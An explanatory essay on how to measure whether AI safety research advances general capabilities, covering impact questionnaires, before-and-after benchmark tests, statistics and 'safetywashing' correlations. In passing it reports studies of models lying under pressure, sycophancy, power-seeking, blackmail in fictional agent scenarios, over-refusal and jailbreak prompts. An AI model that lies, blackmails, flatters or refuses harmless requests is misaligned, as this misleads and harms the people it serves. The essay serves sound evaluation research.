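Authors had a financial incentive to write about existential risk in the year the sheet appeared. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced that a workshop at one of the main machine learning conferences would give $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about that risk. Because the awards were for good explanations, a paper that obviously advanced capabilities as a side effect could have won one if its author acknowledged this.

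*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper about RLHF when the people giving feedback differ in expertise, answers the questionnaire with unusual frankness. It answers the tick-box questions in prose and concedes that better reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's ratings, could lead to further capability gains and hasten existential risk. Reward modelling could also reduce the expertise needed to train a model, which would let more people build advanced systems for antisocial purposes.

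The team expected such improvements to do more good than harm because they help AI systems with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. Without them, AI progress on those tasks might lag behind progress on tasks with easily measured goals, such as maximising profit. But the team was unsure, referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposite view, and thought the paper's details were unlikely to sway anyone with strong opinions about reward modelling. Readers can see from this sheet which assumption the verdict depends on, though they can't get the verdict itself from it.

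*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) includes a completed questionnaire, although the paper presents no model or algorithm. It proposes considering whose values AI should follow at four levels (individual, organisational, national and global) and applies this to online content moderation. In answer to question 10, Hou and Green say the paper hastens AI capabilities only as any comprehensive model of society might. They worry more that someone could use it to create conflict between the levels, but argue that malicious groups already know how to do that. Of the two checks, only the questionnaire suits a paper like this, because there is nothing to measure before and after.

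Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, answered question 9: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." This is the most concrete response in any of these sheets, because it describes something they did about the problem. However, readers can't check it, since they can't tell what the researchers removed or whether the researchers recognised everything that mattered.

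*Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes ways to read and control what goes on inside a model. Its sheet relies on the argument that the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general capabilities don't improve broadly. The researcher with the steering method could have made the same argument, but her model did better on the exam. This argument is a reason to expect a small effect, but she would still have to measure it. Under question 10, the team raised a danger that no benchmark would reveal: people might worry less about deceptive AI, and developers or countries might race harder as a result.

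*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) studies unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model so that malicious users can't exploit it. The sheet's answer to question 9 is that unlearning removes specific capabilities and doesn't improve general ones. This is a stronger position than most authors can take, because the method is meant to make the model worse at something.

Completed sheets appear in papers from late 2022 to early 2024. Later ones are hard to find, though some probably exist. Some authors used the sheet to give a reason, others gave a measurement, and Fluri and colleagues reported a deletion, so it is difficult to compare sheets across papers.

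### The before-and-after test

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure the effects of a method. The researcher chooses a model and records its scores on a safety metric and several benchmarks of general capabilities. She then applies her method, changes nothing else, and runs the same tests again. She reports the changes in both safety and capabilities scores, even if the capability results make her paper look less like safety research.

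Hendrycks and Mazeika give two examples of capability measures, the reward an agent earns in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Someone working on language models would use exams and reasoning tests. The LinEAS team reported results on TruthfulQA as a safety metric and MMLU as a capability benchmark. A single exam can miss a gain in programming or planning, so it is better to use several different benchmarks.

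They ask whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, which is a stricter requirement than asking whether it does so when applied for safety. Suppose the steering method adds one point to the exam score when the researcher tunes it on examples of truthful answers. If she tuned it on exam questions instead, it might add four. A company that wants a more capable model will tune it that way, so the larger figure is closer to the effect of publishing the method. She can run this experiment privately, without publishing the recipe.

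### The anomaly-detection plot

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if safety normally improves as models get more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika show this by plotting image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their performance at detecting anomalies. Researchers often measure anomaly detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal input (50% for guessing).

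Ordinary models form an upward trend in the plot. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend and, according to the caption, doesn't make it safer than it would be by default. A method that mainly improves anomaly detection puts the model above the trend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models gain half a point of AUROC, the safety metric, for each point of accuracy, and that the starting model has 70% accuracy and 75% AUROC. One method raises accuracy to 76% and AUROC to 78%. The trend predicts 78% AUROC at that accuracy, so none of the 3-point gain is beyond the trend. Another method raises accuracy to 71% and AUROC to 84%. The trend predicts 75.5%, so 8.5 points of the 9-point gain are beyond the trend.

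The trend represents what would probably have happened anyway. Other researchers will keep making classifiers more accurate, and anomaly detection will improve as they do. Publishing the first method brings forward a safety gain that was already coming, along with the capability gain that produces it.

### Reading the numbers in a real paper

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) includes both a completed sheet and detailed benchmark results, so a reader can compare the two. The paper presents a simpler alternative to RLHF. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences picks the best one, and the language model learns to imitate it. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original. On the sheet, Mukobi and colleagues report "no significant change in capabilities but a significant improvement in safety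 benchmarks".

The table gives some of their scores for three models with about 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). LLaMA is a pretrained model, and Alpaca is a version of it that other researchers trained to follow instructions.

| Test | LLaMA (%) | Alpaca (%) | SuperHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general exam | 31.2 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| Common-sense reasoning, average of seven tests | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
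| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| Ethics test on virtues | 20.9 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Harmlessness | 51.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |

The result depends heavily on which model counts as "before". The SuperHF model scores 3.3 points higher on MMLU than LLaMA, which looks like a capability externality, but only 0.1 points higher than Alpaca. Alpaca is probably the right choice, because in related tests Mukobi and colleagues label the SuperHF model as built on Alpaca. In that case, almost all of the capability gain came from the earlier training, but so did most of the safety gain. An author who measured safety against LLaMA and capabilities against Alpaca would make her method look better than it is, even if all her numbers were accurate.

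The SuperHF model's safety results are mixed compared with Alpaca's. It scores 3.2 points higher on the virtues test, which is more than three times the standard error (how much a score typically varies by chance). It scores 1.3 points higher on TruthfulQA, which is less than the standard error of about 2.1 points. Its harmlessness score is almost the same, and it does slightly worse on several other ethics tests.

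The capability result is also less reassuring than it seems, because the MMLU averages have a margin of about 3.5 points either way. Taken at face value, that margin is compatible with either no change or a gain of several points.

### How many questions are enough

The size of the noise depends on the number of questions. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the researcher uses different questions before and after, chance affects both scores, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which here is about 4 points. For a 1-point difference to be significant, she would need about 16,000 questions in each run.

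She can do much better by using the same questions in both runs and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose 3% of the answers change from wrong to right and 2% change from right to wrong. The score rises by 1 point, and the 95% of questions whose answers didn't change add no noise, so the difference reaches significance with about 1,900 questions. An unpaired comparison treats the runs as if they came from two unrelated models that each get 70% right, which would differ on 42% of the questions.

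| Comparison | Smallest significant difference with 1,000 questions | Questions per run for a 1-point difference to be significant | Questions per run for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions in each run | 4.0 points | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| Same questions, 20% of results change | 2.8 points | 7,700 | 16,000 |
| Same questions, 5% of results change | 1.4 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |

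The last column is more useful for planning a test. If the true gain is 1 point, the measured gain will fall below 1 point about half the time, and a test only just large enough to detect a 1-point gain will miss it in those cases.

Noise is especially awkward here because the researcher usually hopes to find no capability gain, and almost any method will show "no significant change" if the test is small enough. She should therefore report the largest gain that her data can't rule out. If two unpaired runs of 1,000 questions give identical scores, the true gain could still be about 4 points. If the best models have been gaining 12 points a year on the exam, that is four months of progress. Publishing the method wouldn't necessarily advance the whole field by that much, but the identical scores wouldn't show that the effect is negligible.

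Adding benchmarks creates the opposite problem. With ten independent benchmarks and no real effect on any, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change. The researcher should choose her benchmarks before she sees any results and report all of them, so that she can't pick the ones that suit her.

Matching questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In a comparison of 100 runs with different settings, Mukobi and colleagues found that training raised the reward in 85.4% of SuperHF runs but only 15.0% of RLHF runs, and 37% of the RLHF runs broke down altogether. A single trained model is therefore a poor guide to a method's effect. The researcher should repeat the training several times and treat each finished model as one observation, which is expensive with large models.

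### What the test misses

Even a precise measurement can be uninformative if the benchmark is too easy. A model that already answers 97% of the questions correctly can gain at most 3 points, and fewer if some answers in the key are wrong. A rise from 97% to 98% eliminates a third of the model's errors but looks smaller than a rise from 70% to 72%. When scores are this high, error rates are more informative than scores, and a harder benchmark is better still.

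A benchmark can also be too hard. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the models in the SuperHF experiments scored between 31% and 35%. A method that helps a model use what it learned in training might have little effect on the score if the model can answer so few questions without guessing.

This is part of a wider problem with scale, since academic researchers often test their methods on small models while companies apply them to large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting did little for small language models but helped large ones considerably, so a before-and-after test on a small model would have shown almost no capability externality. In question 5 of the sheet, authors state whether they have demonstrated their findings on leading-edge tasks or models. Hendrycks and Mazeika include it because untested solutions are less likely to influence how AI develops, but a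 finding that a method leaves capabilities unchanged is also less certain if no one has tested it on leading-edge models.

A researcher without access to large models can at least test several smaller sizes. If the gain is 0 points at 1 billion parameters, 0.4 at 7 billion and 1.1 at 30 billion, she has reason to expect a larger gain at the size companies use. She would need a large paired test to distinguish gains this small from noise.

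The before-and-after test's most serious omission is the effect of an idea on other people's work. SuperHF left MMLU almost unchanged compared with Alpaca, but it was much easier to implement than RLHF and its training runs failed far less often. Under question 10, Mukobi and colleagues wrote that the difficulty of RLHF had perhaps confined it to large AI laboratories, and that an easier method could lead to more usable chatbots, more hype and faster investment. None of this would affect their model's exam score. The faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket project wouldn't affect an exam score either, because it saves researchers time without changing what GPT-2 knows.

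Papers on evaluation are harder still to check, because they often leave the model as it was. Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in a model's judgements, which reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. They found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave very different odds of winning for the same position after they rotated or mirrored the board. They didn't change the program, so there is no before and after to compare. But a developer could train it to remove the contradictions and might end up with a stronger player. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that work towards passing their checks could improve capabilities. They say this applies to all research focused on evaluation, and they don't consider their own paper particularly likely to have this effect.

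Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend using benchmarks to make a research goal concrete and attract a large community to it. If the goal includes a capability, as truthfulness does, the benchmark will attract people to the capability too.

To judge this kind of effect, the researcher has to ask what a capabilities researcher would do after reading her paper. That reader might follow her suggestion, in a paragraph on future work, to combine her steering method with another technique to raise exam scores. She can cut that paragraph without losing any of the safety result. If the reader would use the steering method itself, editing won't help, and she has to decide whether to share the method at all.

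## Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks general capabilities

A before-and-after test shows a gain in safety only if its safety metric measures safety. Suppose the researcher with the steering method used TruthfulQA. A higher score could come from more knowledge or more honesty. She can't tell which by reading the questions, but she can look at how other models score on them.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) measures how closely dozens of safety benchmarks track general capabilities. It defines safetywashing as presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, and describes three ways it happens. People tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Companies that want to look responsible report safety scores that rise with capabilities. And researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders. A researcher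 could also safetywash by accident if she assumed from TruthfulQA's name that it measures honesty.

### From test results to a correlation

The method has five steps:

1. Test every model on several capability benchmarks, and put the results in a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the rest.
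3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most.
4. Multiply each model's rescaled results by these weights and add them up. The total, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*, is its capabilities score.
5. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that higher means safer. The capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between these results and the capabilities scores.

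Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. They tested 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, and analysed 27 base models separately. The first principal component of the scores explained 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

These percentages depend on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. If every pair of *b* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component, which reduces each model's scores to one number, captures a share (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b* of the variation. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5% for chat models, so with twelve benchmarks the share is (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%. The other 30% or so is lost. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would capture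 only one twelfth of the variation.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) combines benchmarks using a principal component instead of an average. When a reader asked why under a forum post about the study, co-author adamk replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but expected an average to produce very similar results.

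Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. For *n* models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table shows the calculation for five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, with rank 1 as the lowest.

| Capability rank | Safety rank, first benchmark | *d*² | Safety rank, second benchmark | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
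| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Sum of *d*²** | | **2** | | **14** |
| **Correlation** | | **0.9** | | **0.3** |

Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and 30%. A correlation of 90% means that the models rank in almost the same order on the benchmark as they do on capabilities, not that 90% of a safety gain is a capability gain.

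As a check, they also correlated each safety benchmark with the computation used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. For base models, the capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with training computation.

### What they found

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capabilities. These are some of the main results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation, chat models (%) | Capabilities correlation, base models (%) | Compute correlation, chat models (%) |
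|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9 | −48.3 | −31.6 |
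| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1 to −87.5 | −88.4 to −92.5 | −83.0 to −91.1 |

QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks here because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

The ETHICS result shows that more capable models are better at recognising what people consider wrong. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on these. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge are more likely to track capabilities than benchmarks of behaviour, but advise against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

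Similar-sounding benchmarks often gave opposite results, which is a good reason to be cautious. BBQ, a test for social bias, has two kinds of question. Its scores had a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities when the text gave enough information for an answer, but −37.3% when the text was ambiguous. Tests of whether an attacker can make a language model fail also differed. The correlation was 81.5% for one with deliberately difficult questions about the logic of short texts, and −31.4% for another that used prompts people had written to get around a model's refusals.

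For most areas of safety research, Ren and colleagues gave plausible arguments for and against a link with general capabilities before giving the numbers. For example, one can argue that resistance to attacks is separate from capabilities because people don't become more intelligent by becoming resistant to poison, or that the two are linked because no superintelligent system would fall for a trivial trick. A researcher couldn't have used either argument to work out which of these two tests tracked capabilities.

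The WMDP result is less surprising, because WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous subjects and treats a lower score as safer. Nobody could pass off a gain in general knowledge as progress on this benchmark, but a method that made a model worse at everything would look like progress. Researchers who use WMDP to test a method for removing dangerous knowledge therefore also need a general knowledge test, to check that the model kept its other knowledge.

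### The 40% cut-off

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, and an average correlation of 67.5% among their own capability benchmarks. A safety benchmark with a correlation this high is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark.

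The cut-off is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 68%. The interval for TruthfulQA's 81.2% runs from about 62% to 91%, so that result is clearly high. Both intervals should be wider, because the calculation treats the models as independent, but eight of the 26 are versions of Qwen1.5.

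Correlations in the middle are also hard to interpret. MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of only 61.5% with the capabilities score among chat models, even though it was one of the twelve benchmarks in the score. So a safety benchmark at 60% could be measuring something partly separate from capabilities, or a capability that the score captures badly.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

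Whether a property appears to track general capabilities can depend on the formula used to measure it. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The RMS calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy at that level of confidence. Lower is better for both, so the researchers reversed both scales before calculating correlations.

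Across chat models on MMLU, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with the RMS calibration error. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the table above, which gives correlations with the capabilities score.

The difference comes from a part of the Brier score that has nothing to do with calibration. Take the simple version in which a model gives an answer and states its confidence *c* that the answer is correct, and let *a* be the share of answers at that confidence which are correct. Averaged over all answers,

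Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*).

The average of (*a* − *c*)² is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The average of *a*(1 − *a*) is the "refinement" term, which shrinks as a model gets nearly everything right. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 85% |
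| Answers correct | 60% | 95% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0575 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 points | 10 points |

The weaker model is perfectly calibrated, yet the stronger one has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. A developer could train a larger model, report the better Brier score and claim to have improved calibration.

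The RMS calibration error is the better choice for comparing models, but it is not always as independent of capabilities as the figure of 20.1% implies. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, which is above the team's cut-off. On MedQA, the medical test, it was 38.6%.

The Brier score can still be a fair measure of calibration on a single model. If a method only rescales the model's stated confidence, without changing its answers or how it ranks them by confidence, the refinement term stays the same, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but they object to using it across models.

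### What this means for one method

A capabilities correlation describes how benchmark scores vary with general capabilities across a set of models, but the researcher with the steering method wants to know what her method does to one model. If steering raises the TruthfulQA score by 6 points and a large enough set of capability tests shows no change, the benchmark's 81.2% correlation is no reason to call those 6 points a capability gain. Her method would be a capability advance if the capability results rose too, even if the safety benchmark had a low correlation.

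She could, however, use the capabilities score to summarize her results. If she ran the twelve benchmarks on her model before and after steering, and used the weights and rescaling from the chat models, she would get two scores on the same scale. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 on that scale, and the much larger Llama-3 70B scored 4.58. A rise of 0.1 from steering would be about 3% of the gap between those two models, and this single number is easier to judge than twelve separate changes.

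The correlation is more useful for estimating the safety side of the margin calculation. Adamk and colleagues argue that safety problems that shrink as models become more capable will shrink anyway, so safety researchers should work on the others. If they are right, publishing a method that reduces one of these shrinking problems saves few months of safety work, even if the improvement is real.

The argument depends on the benchmark covering the cases that matter. A highly capable model may do well on ETHICS because it knows what people consider wrong, yet still do it when it has a reason to. Adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation with capabilities may simply mean that the benchmark fails to capture the safety property and how it might diverge from them.

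Similarly, GPQA's high correlation with general capabilities is weak evidence about research on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving capabilities, and note that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback in mathematics. They may be right about those methods. But some experiments test whether non-experts can find the right answer by questioning a model, and these use GPQA only as a source of questions. Their main result is how often the non-experts answer correctly, which a model's own GPQA score doesn't measure.

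Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 on a safety benchmark in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, though the strongest model is hardly safer than the weakest. If a method then adds 10 points to a model's score, the gain is far larger than the differences in capability among these models would explain. A reader called nostalgebraist made a similar point in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and suggested reporting how much scores vary across models alongside the correlation. Adamk agreed that a benchmark whose scores vary little is usually hard to use for safetywashing, even if its correlation is high.

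### Low correlations and bad benchmarks

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation of about zero. Noise can also hide a strong relationship. If chance accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in a benchmark's scores and capabilities account for the rest, the correlation will be about √0.1, or 32%, which is below the cut-off.

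*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one harmless or unsafe. One possible score is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels harmless. Across 20 models, specificity had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. But a model that called every record harmless would have perfect specificity, so the measure is useless on its own.

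R-Judge's official measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Its correlation with MMLU was much higher, at 0.76. But a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A researcher who looked only at the correlations would miss both problems.

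A low or negative correlation can also occur because less capable models fail at harmful tasks they attempt. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ranked, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed.

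### Norms that erode

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues argue that norms for responsibly using benchmarks that correlate with capabilities have historically been weak. They are replying to a common objection, that researchers can hold the model fixed or use a metric that adjusts for capabilities. For example, early researchers on corruption robustness (how well image classifiers cope with blur and similar damage to pictures) proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted towards metrics that correlated more strongly with capabilities. When a correlated benchmark becomes popular, people have a strong incentive to raise the score in the easiest way, by using a better model.

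BBQ, a more recent example, includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other prominent developers nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that control for capabilities by design, as the RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term, though they accept that holding the model fixed is still common in some areas, such as anomaly detection.

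This reply matters most to someone about to release a benchmark, because she can't control how people will use it. If its scores have an 80% correlation with general capabilities, other researchers can top the leaderboard by making models more capable. How others might misuse TruthfulQA matters less to someone releasing a method, provided she holds the model fixed in her own tests and reports the capability results.

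Whether a benchmark should track capabilities depends on what people use it for. Adamk and colleagues restrict their argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and exclude "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of capability. For example, a test that a company uses to check whether its model has too much knowledge about weapons ought to track capabilities.

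Ren and colleagues make three recommendations:

- People who create safety benchmarks should report the capabilities correlation.
- They should look for safety properties that are separate from capabilities.
- Developers should claim an improvement in safety only if they have improved safety relative to capabilities.

They add that researchers should regularly measure the correlations again as training techniques change.

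### How the choice of models changes the result

Another reader of the forum post, shash42, thought the correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to draw on, so capabilities and safety would rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive even if its questions stayed the same.

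Shash42 also pointed out that someone could lower a correlation by choosing models that have had safety training. In the five-model example, the first benchmark had a correlation of 0.9. If its creator replaced the weakest model with a version that had enough safety training to score highest on safety, the safety ranks would become 5, 1, 3, 2 and 4. The correlation would fall to −0.1, even though the benchmark hadn't changed.

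Adamk agreed that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks people choose, that nobody should read them as causal, and that they may not persist. Adamk thinks the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques. A draft of the study emphasized this more, although the differences between chat and base models were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected.

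Wang and colleagues show that correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity was 0.85 across their first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. They also initially thought they had found a trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

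Anyone who reports a capabilities correlation should list the models and explain how they chose them. It also helps to recalculate the correlation leaving out one developer's models at a time, as Wang and colleagues did. If the result depends on a single company's models, it may reflect how that company trains them.

### A broader check in 2026

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. They grouped benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They didn't calculate a capabilities score.

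Their results support part of *Safetywashing*. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capabilities were strongly negative.

Desai and colleagues also looked at the answers to individual questions. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, one number per model should predict its answers on both about as well as two separate numbers. They measured prediction quality with AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1. Using two numbers instead of one improved AUROC by only 0.012, both for pairs of capability benchmarks and for pairs of an ethics and a capability benchmark. By this test, the ethics benchmarks were no more separate from the capability benchmarks than the capability benchmarks were from one another.

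Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on tests of refusal and badly on tests of over-refusal. Using two numbers improved prediction by 0.062 for these two groups, more than for any other pairing. A researcher who wants to show that her method makes a model refuse the right requests should use both kinds of test, because a model that treats every request the same way can do well on one of them.

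The study also shows that benchmarks can correlate because they share a format, which a single correlation can hide. For a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted a pair's correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others.

A shared question format may have raised some of the 2024 correlations. The 81.2% for TruthfulQA is for its multiple-choice version, and many of the twelve capability benchmarks are multiple choice too. When Ren and colleagues had models write their own answers and another model judge whether these were true, the correlation fell to 32.8%. But a model can score well on that measure by saying "I have no comment". When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%. MT-Bench, in which a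 language model grades written answers, still had a correlation of 78.7%, so format can't be the whole explanation.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

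They don't separate general ability from the more specific things that benchmarks measure, which a capabilities score is meant to do, but they suggest this as future work. They released their data, so someone with a new safety benchmark can run it on some of the same models and calculate correlations at relatively low cost.

### Honesty as a test case

MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, looks like the kind of benchmark *Safetywashing* called for. Ren and colleagues designed it to separate honesty from accuracy, and found that honesty correlated negatively with training computation while accuracy correlated positively. They didn't report a correlation with a capabilities score. Training computation is often a good substitute for that score, as it was for TruthfulQA, but it was only a rough one for MACHIAVELLI.

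MASK's scoring may also make capable models look somewhat less honest. A model can lie only when it has a consistent belief, but its honesty score is the share of all questions on which it doesn't lie. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the questions and another on 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure. They lie on 30% and 45% of the questions, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%, although they are equally willing to lie. If larger models have consistent beliefs on more questions, this may explain part of the negative correlation. The share of its consistent beliefs that a model contradicts would be a better measure for comparing models of different sizes.

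MASK is still more informative than TruthfulQA for the steering method, which doesn't change the model's size. But the researcher should also check how often the model evades questions, because MASK doesn't count evasion as lying.

### Reasoning models and newer indexes

The 2024 correlations come from models without the long step-by-step reasoning that developers have since trained into many systems. There is reason to expect some of these correlations to change. Early language models did worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend reversed in later, larger models. Adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to predict the same reversal for sycophancy.

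Later evidence on reasoning models is limited. In the MASK tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lied on 42.9% of questions, compared with 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning model o3-mini lied more often than GPT-4o, at 48.6% compared with 44.5%. These results don't suggest that reasoning has a consistent effect on honesty, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

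Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and their findings held in both groups. This supports the general pattern, but it doesn't test reasoning models separately, since developers also released many ordinary chat models after that date.

Wang and colleagues, who included a few reasoning models, found less stable results. They tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these actions across 21 models, but −0.16 across 40, after the researchers added newer models and a few others. The correlation between capability and resisting prompts designed to get around refusals rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Neither change was statistically clear, but a researcher who relied on the negative correlation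 from 2024 for resisting such prompts could easily be wrong about current models.

The capabilities score is also dated. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 100%, 95.8% and 94.4% on three of their capability benchmarks. On benchmarks this easy, the best models of 2026 would mostly tie or differ by chance.

The Capabilities Index published by the research organisation Epoch AI could take its place. It is newer and combines many benchmarks, including harder ones, into one number per model. Spearman's correlation needs only a ranking, so the calculation would be the same. But if the index included the safety benchmark being tested, the two would correlate partly because the benchmark's scores help determine the index. This could happen, since Ren and colleagues treated GPQA as a safety benchmark and Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability.

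A new index would also change the correlations. On the same 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that one R-Judge measure (the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records) had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU but 0.49 with GPQA. To separate the effect of a new index from the effect of new models, someone would have to calculate correlations with both the old and new indexes on the same models.

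Using only the best models could hide the correlation, because they are close together in capability. In the five-model example, the first benchmark had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but the models ranked third and fourth on capability are in the opposite order on safety. Someone who compared only those two would conclude that capability makes models less safe. The sample therefore needs weaker models as well, preferably ones trained with similar techniques to the model the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

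## Releasing a result in stages, from a few trusted people to the public

By showing her method to a few people first, a researcher can learn some of what others will do with it, which she can't learn from benchmarks.

### The ladder of audiences

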